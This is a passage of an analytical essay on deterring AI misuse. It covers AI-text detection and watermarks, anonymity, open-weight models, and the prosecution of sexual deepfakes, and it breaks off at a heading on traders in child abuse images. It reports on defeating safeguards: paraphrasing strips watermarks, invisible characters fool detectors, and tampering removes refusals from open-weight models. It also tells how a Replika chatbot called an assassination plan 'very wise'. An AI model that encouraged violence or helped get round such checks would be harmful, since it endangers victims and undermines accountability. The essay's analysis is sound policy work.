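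The estimate leaves out offences that victims never report, which makes enforcement look better than it is. But one arrest may account for thousands of incidents, so a frequent offender runs a higher risk than the rate per incident implies. The invented chain, in which 1 in 36 reported offences ends in a conviction, if anything assumes more effective enforcement than the estimate does.

A draft United Nations study from 2013, which Peters and Jordan also describe, gives higher numbers. In the six countries that had figures on suspects, most of them European, police recorded an average of about 25 suspects for every 100 recorded offences of hacking and computer fraud. But recording a suspect falls well short of making an arrest, and the one eastern European country that could count convictions put them below 10 per cent of offences. Most of the nearly 70 countries in the survey had no figures.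 Both estimates predate today's AI tools, so they provide a historical baseline but can't show whether AI has made offenders easier or harder to catch.

### Recognising generated text

Software can now identify AI-written text very accurately when nobody is trying to fool it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on 36,427 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 texts by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One member of the team works for Pangram, but other researchers have reached similar results. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked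 Pangram first of seven detectors, with a score of 0.98 against 0.91 for its rival GPTZero. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither product wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts, although with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

Tampering with human-written text can make detectors flag it as AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine research detectors, each set to flag 1 per cent of human documents, on human documents that had been altered. After paraphrasing, one detector flagged 20 per cent of them and another 14 per cent. Adding invisible characters made a third flag 98 per cent. Pangram was not among the nine, so the best commercial tools may do better. Still, a defence lawyer could use such results to cast doubt on a detector's verdict, and a politician could tamper with a genuine leaked memo to make it look fake.

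Detection can sometimes also identify the company whose model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues asked several models to do this for stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The best three picked the right company for about 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35 per cent of those from the other eight companies. They could almost never name the exact model if it was recent. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest, did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

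Some of the errors would lead an investigator to the wrong company. The best three attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Anthropic's Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output. Police who trusted this result would demand records that Anthropic does not have.

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a clue that the developer adds deliberately. A language model chooses each word from several plausible candidates, and where the choice doesn't matter much, a random number decides. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few words that came before. The text looks normal to readers, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced, and work out how likely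 it is that Claude was involved. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A text watermark needs enough free word choices to work. A short passage offers few, and so does a factual sentence with only one right next word. OpenAI's text watermark has these limits. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) when set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked text by mistake. Many scam messages and social media posts are shorter than that. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

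Even on unedited text, a detector with those rates works poorly for searching large numbers of posts. Suppose police check 100,000 posts, of which the model wrote 100. The detector flags 80 of those but also about 1,000 others, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged posts came from the model. It is more useful for checking a single blackmail letter. If investigators already think there is an even chance that the model wrote the letter, a positive result raises that to about 99 per cent.

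Courts would want to know the error rates of watermark detectors, and these are unstable. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three text watermarks against the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether scientific evidence is admissible. The detectors missed 70 to 83 per cent of unaltered marked texts. They then had a small AI model paraphrase the texts while keeping the meaning. Of the 200 paraphrases whose originals had a detected mark, 199 lost it. None of the watermarks met more than two of the five criteria.

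Their test was small, with 30 original texts for each method, and it used open-source versions rather than the systems Google or OpenAI run. A larger study they cite found that SynthID's detection rate was 99.8 per cent on untouched text, far higher than in their test, but fell to 49.8 per cent after moderate paraphrasing. The dispute is therefore about how well watermarks work on unaltered text. Both studies found that rewording greatly reduces detection, and Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark.

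Images hold a mark better because they have far more places to hide it. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes testing Google's image watermark against 30 common alterations, with the detector set to give a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of unmarked images on average, even under harsh editing. Many companies also add a cryptographically signed record to each file's metadata, following the C2PA standard (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). The signature makes it hard for a forger to fake the issuer, but the record is much easier to remove. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy the record, which is why the company has also added SynthID to its images. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds neither signal, since the picture could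 still have come from OpenAI.

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, on 2 December for systems already on the market. Companies need not mark material that was in circulation before August, according to Cobalt, another law firm. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practical steps, which about 190 organisations have signed.

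This should make careless misuse easier to recognise. A fake photograph generated with a mainstream app and posted unedited will probably carry a mark. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, but a blackmailer is very unlikely to comply.

Detecting that content is AI-generated does not reveal who made it. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation, and OpenAI says on a help page that its checking tool does not identify who created the content. Police can still learn from a mark which company to ask. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists law enforcement among the bodies that can apply to use its detector. If the detector finds a match and Anthropic still holds the conversation, it could in principle search its records for the text and find the account. Even then, the account holder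 may have used Claude only to translate or proofread someone else's writing.

### Hiding the person behind the account

An account is only a lead, and users can keep it from being traced to them in several ways. A virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through its own server, so websites see the server's address instead of the user's, though the VPN company may still know who the customer is. Tor sends traffic through a series of volunteers' computers so that no single computer has both the user's address and the destination's. These tools are free or cheap, but few visitors to the seized booter sites used them, and the schoolboy with the nudify app probably hasn't thought about hiding his address.

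Investigators can also trace payments. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies are pseudonymous, meaning anyone can see the payments but the accounts have no names on them. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that users often lose this protection when they change the money into ordinary currency, because many exchanges must check their customers' identity. Offenders can use lax exchanges or "mixers", services that obscure where the money came from. But the public ledger is permanent, so investigators who connect an address to a person years later can still see all its payments.

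When someone misuses AI through a stolen account, the company's records are accurate but point to an innocent customer. Investigators then have to work out who took over the account, and they may question the customer in the meantime. This is one reason a name in a company's log shouldn't be enough to convict anyone without other evidence, such as data from the suspect's own device.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can put more steps between a person and an act. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin" identity for a link between everything an AI does and a human answerable for it. The paper describes a hypothetical household that asks an assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because something broke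 into a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that gave the order.

That family was innocent, but a criminal could create the same confusion on purpose. Marino and Juels warn that there may be no way to identify or switch off an agent that runs on a decentralised network, holds its own cryptocurrency and operates under a pseudonym. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people. A site called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise errands, such as bringing a cold Pepsi to a man outside a Barcelona club. If an agent hired a courier to collect a victim's cash, the police might well arrest the courier. But the courier might know nothing of the crime and have dealt only with software whose user is anonymous.

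Arbel and colleagues propose a legal scheme in which agents would act through registered companies with identifiable human owners and would need a digital certificate to sign a contract or spend money. They expect voluntary adoption to fall short and want legal mandates. Fraudsters have no reason to register, so the scheme would affect them only if banks and platforms refused to deal with agents that had no certificate, as banks already refuse customers who won't prove who they are.

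### When using AI makes people easier to catch

There is a strong argument that AI has made it easier for the police to identify offenders. Forging a letter by hand leaves no record with a third party, but someone who asks a hosted chatbot to write it has normally opened an account, connected from an IP address, perhaps paid with a bank card, and described in writing what he wants. The provider can keep all of these records, and a court can order it to hand them over. The tool itself can also have access to identifying details. In an early run of their experiment, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account holder's email address when they asked it who had written a text.

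Chat records are especially useful for proving intent, often the hardest thing to establish. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion on the chatbot app Replika in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence after he climbed the wall with a crossbow. At sentencing in 2023, the judge considered the conversations and found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had acted.

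Police caught Chail without the chat logs, which later helped to explain his behaviour. Cases like his are therefore limited evidence that logs help identify misusers. In the invented chain, such records might raise the chance of conviction at the last step from a half to three quarters, which would raise the overall chance from 1 in 180 to 1 in 120. The effect would be larger if the records also gave investigators another way to find an unknown suspect.

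Investigators can use AI to find people too. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments from the discussion site Reddit, written after its training data ended, with no list of candidates and no access to the web. It named the account behind 31 per cent of them, and behind 69 per cent where the writer had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year. When it put its confidence at 25 per cent or higher, it was correct 87 per cent of the time. This probably raises the risk of identification for a propagandist who also posts under another name.

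Attributions that are wrong 13 per cent of the time can start an inquiry but aren't enough to convict someone. The method also works badly on people who have published little, and it almost always fails on AI-written text. For public peer reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated, the models named the author only 1 to 4 per cent of the time. Someone who has a chatbot write his threats therefore hides his own style, but he also creates a log that investigators could use. Style can be forged as well. When Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate 166 Reddit users it knew well and could recognise, it later attributed at least one of the fakes to the real user in 45 per cent of cases.

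Whether AI makes a misuser easier to identify probably depends on how careful the person is. A teenager using his own phone, or a fraudster who pays for a chatbot with his own card, is easier to catch than he would have been without AI. A professional who uses a stolen account and a cryptocurrency mixer may be no easier to catch than before. Logs also deter only people who know about them. Chail, for example, confided in his chatbot as if nobody else would ever read the messages. Publicity about convictions based on chat records could lead others to expect that their own chats will be read, but it could also lead more determined misusers to download a model and run it at home, where no company keeps a log.

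## What do open-weight models take away from enforcement?

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and offer those models only through a hosted service. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

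If the voice-cloning fraudster writes his scripts with a hosted chatbot, the provider has his account details and logs. The model may also refuse to write them, and staff who notice what he is doing can close the account and report him to the police. He avoids all of this if he runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

Running a model at home isn't always practical, though. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Even compressed, it would need dozens of times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Someone who wants to use the largest models will probably rent a server, and the server company will then have a record of the customer.

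| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment record | With the provider | With the server company | None |
| Log of prompts | With the provider | Only if the user keeps one | Only if the user keeps one |
| Refusals | Yes, and the provider can strengthen them | Yes, until the user removes them | Yes, until the user removes them |
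| Who can cut the user off | The provider | The server company, if it finds out | Nobody |

A developer that releases a model's weights also can't fix or withdraw the copies on other people's machines. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of tricks that get past the safeguards of two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies can patch or withdraw those models.

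### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but the results vary widely. In tests by the French company Mistral, its own Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused 51 per cent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

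These figures describe the models as their developers published them, but anyone who has the weights can change the models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection against tampering. Tampering raised every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while each model kept at least nine tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

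A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on biological threats from the training data and trained models on the rest. The filtered models were as good as unfiltered ones at other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining designed to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question.

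Filtering worked much less well for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model still solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Fraud and propaganda are even harder to filter out, because a scam letter uses the same skills as an honest one. Durable safeguards may therefore hinder someone seeking a biological weapon, but they offer almost no protection against most of the misuse that courts deal with.

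### How capable downloadable models are

Three strong open-weight models came out within five weeks in late 2026. On 29 October, Mistral published Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot released that model's weights in early November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

Open-weight models match the best hosted models on some tests but are far behind on long tasks. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Ergo 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 71.3 per cent for the hosted Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo completed 20.5 per cent of Amazon's longest tasks and Kimi 13.1 per cent, while the hosted Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6 per cent.

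The *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind hosted ones in general ability in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar delay for hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

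A half-year delay matters to attackers who need the newest hacking skills, but hardly to a fraudster who wants a convincing letter or a boy who wants a fake picture, since older and smaller models can produce both. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

### Do misusers choose them?

Some of the best evidence that misusers run models locally comes from a hosted model's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked it to polish internal reports on "cyber special operations", which involved covert propaganda and harassment. The reports mentioned using locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. When ChatGPT refused to help plan one campaign, the operation apparently went ahead without it.

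Four months later, however, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more Chinese operations, both using ChatGPT. Their operators had to connect through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose an American model when the Chinese strategy favours local ones.

The people whose accounts OpenAI banned perhaps had little to fear from being logged, because no American court is likely to reach them. People who live where the police can arrest them have the strongest reason to avoid a provider's logs. A careful fraudster in London who works entirely on his own machine would never appear in OpenAI's reports, so these reports can't show how common such people are.

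Fear of being caught is one reason to use an open-weight model, and price is another. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

### What still leaves a trace

Open-weight models do not end deterrence for crimes that involve other people. In one invented case, the AI account and the bank transfer each give investigators a 1 in 9 chance of reaching a fraudster, and his overall chance of conviction is about 1 in 95. If he runs the model at home, only the bank transfer is left, and the chance of conviction falls to 1 in 180. He would pay $200,000 to avoid the sentence, so his expected penalty drops from about $2,100 to $1,100. But he would have made the scam calls anyway, because they earn him $10,000.

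In this case, the local model weakens denial more than it weakens the threat of punishment. The fraudster was never much afraid of the provider's logs, so the main change is that he no longer faces refusals or bans.

A scammer who runs an open-weight model still needs to find victims, reach them and take their money. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write its messages but also relied on paid social media advertisements, Telegram accounts, bank transfers and digital wallets. Switching to a local model would have hidden the writing from OpenAI but left the other traces. Propagandists still need an audience, and one Chinese campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT lost almost 200 social media accounts within days, by its operators' own count.

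Some offences never leave the offender's computer. Someone who generates sexual images of a child at home and shows them to nobody needs no payment, recipient or host. If the images depict a real child, she may never find out. The police would have to come across the computer for another reason, perhaps because he had traded other images or someone in the house had reported him. If he knows this, a longer sentence is unlikely to deter him.

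This person also won't see the warnings that Prichard and others tested, because websites and search engines display them. The best remaining opportunity to intervene is when he downloads the model. The site could show a warning or refuse to carry models built for this purpose, but people can also pass copies to each other directly.

Planning an attack falls between these two types. Jaswant Singh Chail's conversations with his chatbot helped a judge understand why he took a crossbow to a royal residence. Someone who confided in a local model would leave no such record with a company, but he would still have to buy the weapon and travel to the target.

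### The marginal-risk argument

One defence of open release is that the marginal risk is low, meaning that a new model makes little extra harm possible beyond what people could already do with hosted models, older downloads or no AI at all. For example, if last year's model already writes good scam letters, publishing a better model adds little to fraud.

The argument also works well for propaganda. OpenAI found that when different accounts posted material from a single AI-written batch, views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000 per post. The difference probably came mostly from the accounts' follower numbers, so a better model would have done little for the least-read post. Even for hacking, a single release may add little. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent, so anyone looking for an open-weight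 hacking model already had a better one than Kimi.

The weakness of this reasoning is that every publisher can use it. Each release seems to add almost no risk compared with the one before, yet Moonshot's models went from 33.3 to 81 per cent on that test in about three months. The comparison also leaves out the months between a hosted model and its open-weight equivalent, which AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare. That head start can matter a great deal. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The marginal risk is therefore probably small for scam letters and much larger for hacking.

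Open-weight models also have real benefits. AISI lists several, including that users can adapt a model to a particular task and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. AISI's own safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Mistral stresses the independence that a government or company gains by running a model on machines it controls. Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

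The benefits of open-weight models are hard to separate from the risks because both come from users being able to run the models without sending their data to anyone. A hospital can process patient records privately this way, and a blackmailer can do the same with his victims' photographs.

### Threatening the publisher

A penalty for publishing a dangerous model can influence only later releases, because it cannot recall the copies people already have. Publishers look much easier to deter than most misusers, since they announce their releases, have money and reputations to lose, and have lawyers who tell them what the law requires.

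Publishers can change their behaviour before a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut its training data and that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It is unclear whether fear of a penalty influenced either company. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain hosted models but so far not open-weight ones, The Next Web reports.

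If a publisher were liable only when someone used its model to cause harm, a victim would have to prove which model the offender had used. If the offender ran the model at home, no provider would have a log showing this, and the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested mistook most of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. A duty to test a model before publishing it would be easier to enforce, because the release is public.

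Such a duty would still not apply abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any open-weight model on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. If an American penalty persuaded Amazon not to publish its next model, a misuser could download Moonshot's instead. The threat would work best if the countries where the leading publishers are based, including China, imposed similar duties. Even then, it would do nothing about a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from an existing model and posts the result under a pseudonym.

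## Can the law deter people who make sexual deepfakes?

Most people who make sexual deepfakes don't need to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, because they can use "nudify" apps and websites. These services advertise on social media and the largest adult websites, as Beck explains in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, an article on the first American prosecutions. Someone who uses one on his own phone, perhaps paying with his own card, is easy to trace. If he knows the person in the picture, she may well guess who made it. He has a school place or a job to lose, and he gains very little from the image.

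For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read the opening messages of 1,000 threads from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for sexual images. About 86 per cent were requests for a sexual deepfake. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, not celebrities, and users often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

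Many perpetrators don't think they are doing much wrong. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia. According to an NZCity news report on the research, the perpetrators frequently played down what they had done, and the behaviour had become normal among young men. Their main motives were money, curiosity, revenge and the approval of friends. Some of the money came from sextortion, the threat to release sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images.

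Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, and people willing to discuss such acts with a criminologist may not be typical. In surveys summarised by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the public in several countries overwhelmingly condemned making and sharing these images, though some people were more tolerant of viewing them. A young man whose friends laugh at a fake nude may therefore badly misjudge how his employer or his mother would react.

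### What the new laws forbid

The United States, Britain and Italy all passed laws on deepfakes in 2025, but they chose different acts to punish.

| | United States | England and Wales | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force 19 May 2025 | In force 6 February 2026 | Signed 23 September 2025 |
| The crime | Publishing a sexual deepfake, or threatening to | Making a sexual deepfake of an adult, or asking for one | Spreading a deceptive AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or voice that causes unjust harm |
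| Longest prison term | 2 years if the victim is an adult, 3 if a minor (18 or 30 months for threats) | 6 months | 5 years (the minimum is 1) |

The American law on sexual deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists seven offences, covering real images as well as fakes. All seven involve publishing or threatening to publish, so the Act doesn't prohibit making a deepfake and keeping it. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act doesn't define "publish", and the Service thinks a court might decide that sending an image to one person doesn't count. A boy who sends a fake nude to his best friend might therefore not have broken this law, although laws on child abuse images might apply.

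The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake without consent or to ask for one. Sharing them was already a crime. Asking is a crime even if nobody makes the image, and even if the person asked is abroad. English police probably can't catch an anonymous forum member abroad who makes deepfakes to order, but they may be able to catch his customer in Leeds. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government was slow to bring the offences into force, and did so after a scandal over sexualised pictures that people had made with Grok, X's chatbot.

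Italy's offence has the heaviest penalty but may be hard to prove. The material must be able to pass as genuine, so a man who posts a picture in a section labelled "Fakes" could argue that it deceived nobody. Prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim, though they can act without one if she lacks legal capacity because of her age.

If the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, the British offences should deter better than the Italian one, because they cover more acts and require prosecutors to prove less. But images that people make and keep to themselves rarely come to light. The law firm DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes enforcement online, where people can be anonymous, as the real test of the British law.

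### How many people have faced charges

Beck found three people whom federal prosecutors had charged under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by July 2026, 14 months after it came into force. All were adults, and none was especially careful. A 51-year-old from New Jersey allegedly posted deepfakes of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to his driving licence records. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, including one album made from high school yearbook photographs.

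The third, James Strahler of Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. But Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that the sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of child sexual abuse. The deepfake charge carried at most two years. People who read only the headline may conclude that posting one fake nude leads to 15 years in prison, and that mistake could deter them, much as overestimating the chance of a breath test once deterred British drivers.

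Three federal defendants is very few compared with the scale of the activity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected 42,234 threads from the 4chan section over 11 months. If 86 per cent of them began with a request for a deepfake, there were about 36,000 requests, or 12,000 for each federal defendant. The comparison is crude, since some people post many requests, many live outside the United States, the Act does not forbid asking, and state prosecutors can bring cases under their own laws. But even if only one request in ten led to a crime by a different American, about 1 in 1,200 of those offenders would be a federal defendant.

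Under Becker's rule, a chance of 1 in 1,200 should still deter a man who values the image at $50, provided he would pay more than $60,000 to avoid the penalty. Plenty of people with a career and a family would pay that much. So many carry on anyway, which suggests that they don't know the law or that they treat such a small chance as zero. The cases prosecutors choose may reinforce this, because a man who has made one picture of a colleague can tell himself that the FBI is looking for people with millions of views. Experts also warn in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

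### Posting after the American law passed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to determine whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act reduced the posting of sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The two events came so close together that the study could measure only their combined effect.

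The researchers counted weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed sites between November 2024 and September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the House vote, they combined sections of each site that carried other kinds of pornography into a weighted average (a synthetic control) that had closely followed the deepfake section before the vote. Any gap that opened between the two after the vote was their estimate of the effect.

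Activity rose on all three sites. One site's main deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than the synthetic control, and 111 more newly active contributors (people who had not posted in the previous two months). Another site's AI section gained 103 posts a week. The 4chan section gained about 3,294, but this evidence is weaker because there were only nine other sections to compare it with. Two smaller categories showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that, for many users, "awareness exists, but deterrence does not".

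Some of the rise probably came from people moving from MrDeepfakes, but perhaps not all of it. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks is about 2,560, and an earlier count found only 1,880 people who had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes. The 2,560 may count some people twice, if they stopped posting and later returned. The rise on the same site also began in mid-March, before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act may have contributed. Better AI tools are another possible cause, and the synthetic control could not correct for them because they would increase the number of deepfakes but not of ordinary pornography.

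The study also ended before any court had convicted anyone under the Act. It shows that passing the law did not frighten people off these forums, but it cannot show whether Strahler's sentence later did. The forums may also be unusually hard to influence. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes experts there passing tools and advice on to newcomers. Newcomers also see other people posting every day without consequences.

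To isolate the effect of a deepfake law, researchers would need to count the images people make, including those they never post, in places with and without the law. The companies that run nudify apps could produce this count from their own records, but they have little reason to publish it.

### Teenagers, and whether to prosecute them

We can learn little from figures on adult forums about a fifteen-year-old who makes a sexual deepfake with an app and shares it around his school. He is probably easier to deter than the men on those forums, because he has thought less about the risk and has more people watching him. An on-screen legal warning turned many young men away from a fake site that asked for sexual images, and a school can give much the same warning in person.

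A boy like this is not unusual. *Behind the Screens* (2025), a master's thesis on South Korea's 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes, describes minors as both victims and perpetrators.

*Behind the Screens* cites that overlap as one reason to explore how different generations understand the harm. In the United States, reports of high school pupils using nudify tools on their classmates began in October 2023. Elliston Berry, one of the victims, was 14 when a classmate made explicit images of her, and she later testified before Congress.

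One argument against prosecuting minors is that the penalties are disproportionate. Legislators wrote the laws on child abuse imagery with adult offenders in mind. In Utah, a man received five years in prison for possessing digitally altered child abuse images on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). A boy who makes a sufficiently explicit picture of a classmate may be breaking the same kind of law. If convicted, he could lose a university place or a career, and Nagin's reviews suggest that locking him up would not make him less likely to reoffend.

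Heavy penalties could also make punishment less likely by discouraging victims from reporting. A girl may be angry enough to tell a teacher but unwilling to see a boy from her class go to prison. If half the girls who would have reported an image stay silent for that reason, each boy's chance of punishment halves. Doubling the sentence wouldn't restore the lost deterrence, since a teenager gives little weight to the extra years.

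On the other hand, a fake nude may hurt the girl just as much when the boy who made it is fifteen. If the law exempted minors, teachers could no longer tell pupils that making one is a crime, which is probably the most useful thing they can say. The booter adverts seem to have worked by telling people that online attacks are a crime.

A legislature can keep the offence and still allow a light response the first time. An officer could visit within days, meet the boy's parents and make sure he deletes the images, and the school could suspend him for a week. Strahler was sentenced 20 months after his first charges, and at that pace a fifteen-year-old would be nearly 17 when he was sentenced. Hawaii's HOPE programme is a reason not to expect too much from speed alone, but many of the people on probation there had few other options, whereas a schoolboy can choose not to open the app. Prosecutors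 would still charge boys who blackmail their victims or continue after a warning.

England's new offence of making a sexual deepfake carries at most six months in prison. That penalty is about right, but it applies to the wrong victims, because the offence covers only images that appear to show an adult. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old falls under the law on indecent images of children, which carries much heavier penalties.

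### People who target someone they know

The threat of a penalty may not stop an abuser who torments an ex-partner, even though the police can usually reach him and the victim can often name him. Strahler, for example, met most of the conditions for deterrence but continued the abuse.

In early 2025, a woman Strahler had dated went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, after she and her mother received threats, real nude images and deepfakes. Officers questioned him two days later, and he admitted sending the messages. They charged him with misdemeanours, and a court ordered him to stay away from her. Three months later, one of her colleagues began receiving the images. Police warned him and brought more charges in April, but in June more women reported harassment and the FBI took over the case.

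By then Strahler knew that the police had identified him and would act. He had also posted a $50,000 bond, so he risked losing money as well as his freedom. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* lists more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, so a ban from any one service would have made little difference to him.

A case like this cannot show that most abusers ignore the law, because those who stop after a first police visit never become national news. The early charges were also minor, and the federal Act came into force only after his first two rounds of charges. A few days in jail in January might have deterred him when a court order did not, as the experiment with unpaid fines suggests. But someone who wants to frighten or humiliate a particular person gets much more out of the act than a curious schoolboy does, and a penalty has to outweigh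 that gain. Family ties don't always restrain offenders either. Talker News' *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law* (2026) describes an offender who was the victim's brother-in-law and received two years and two months in prison.

For these abusers, the first report to police matters most because it gives officers a name and a chance to take away the phone. If the abuse continues, holding the abuser in custody protects the victim whether or not it deters him.

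### Traders in child abuse images

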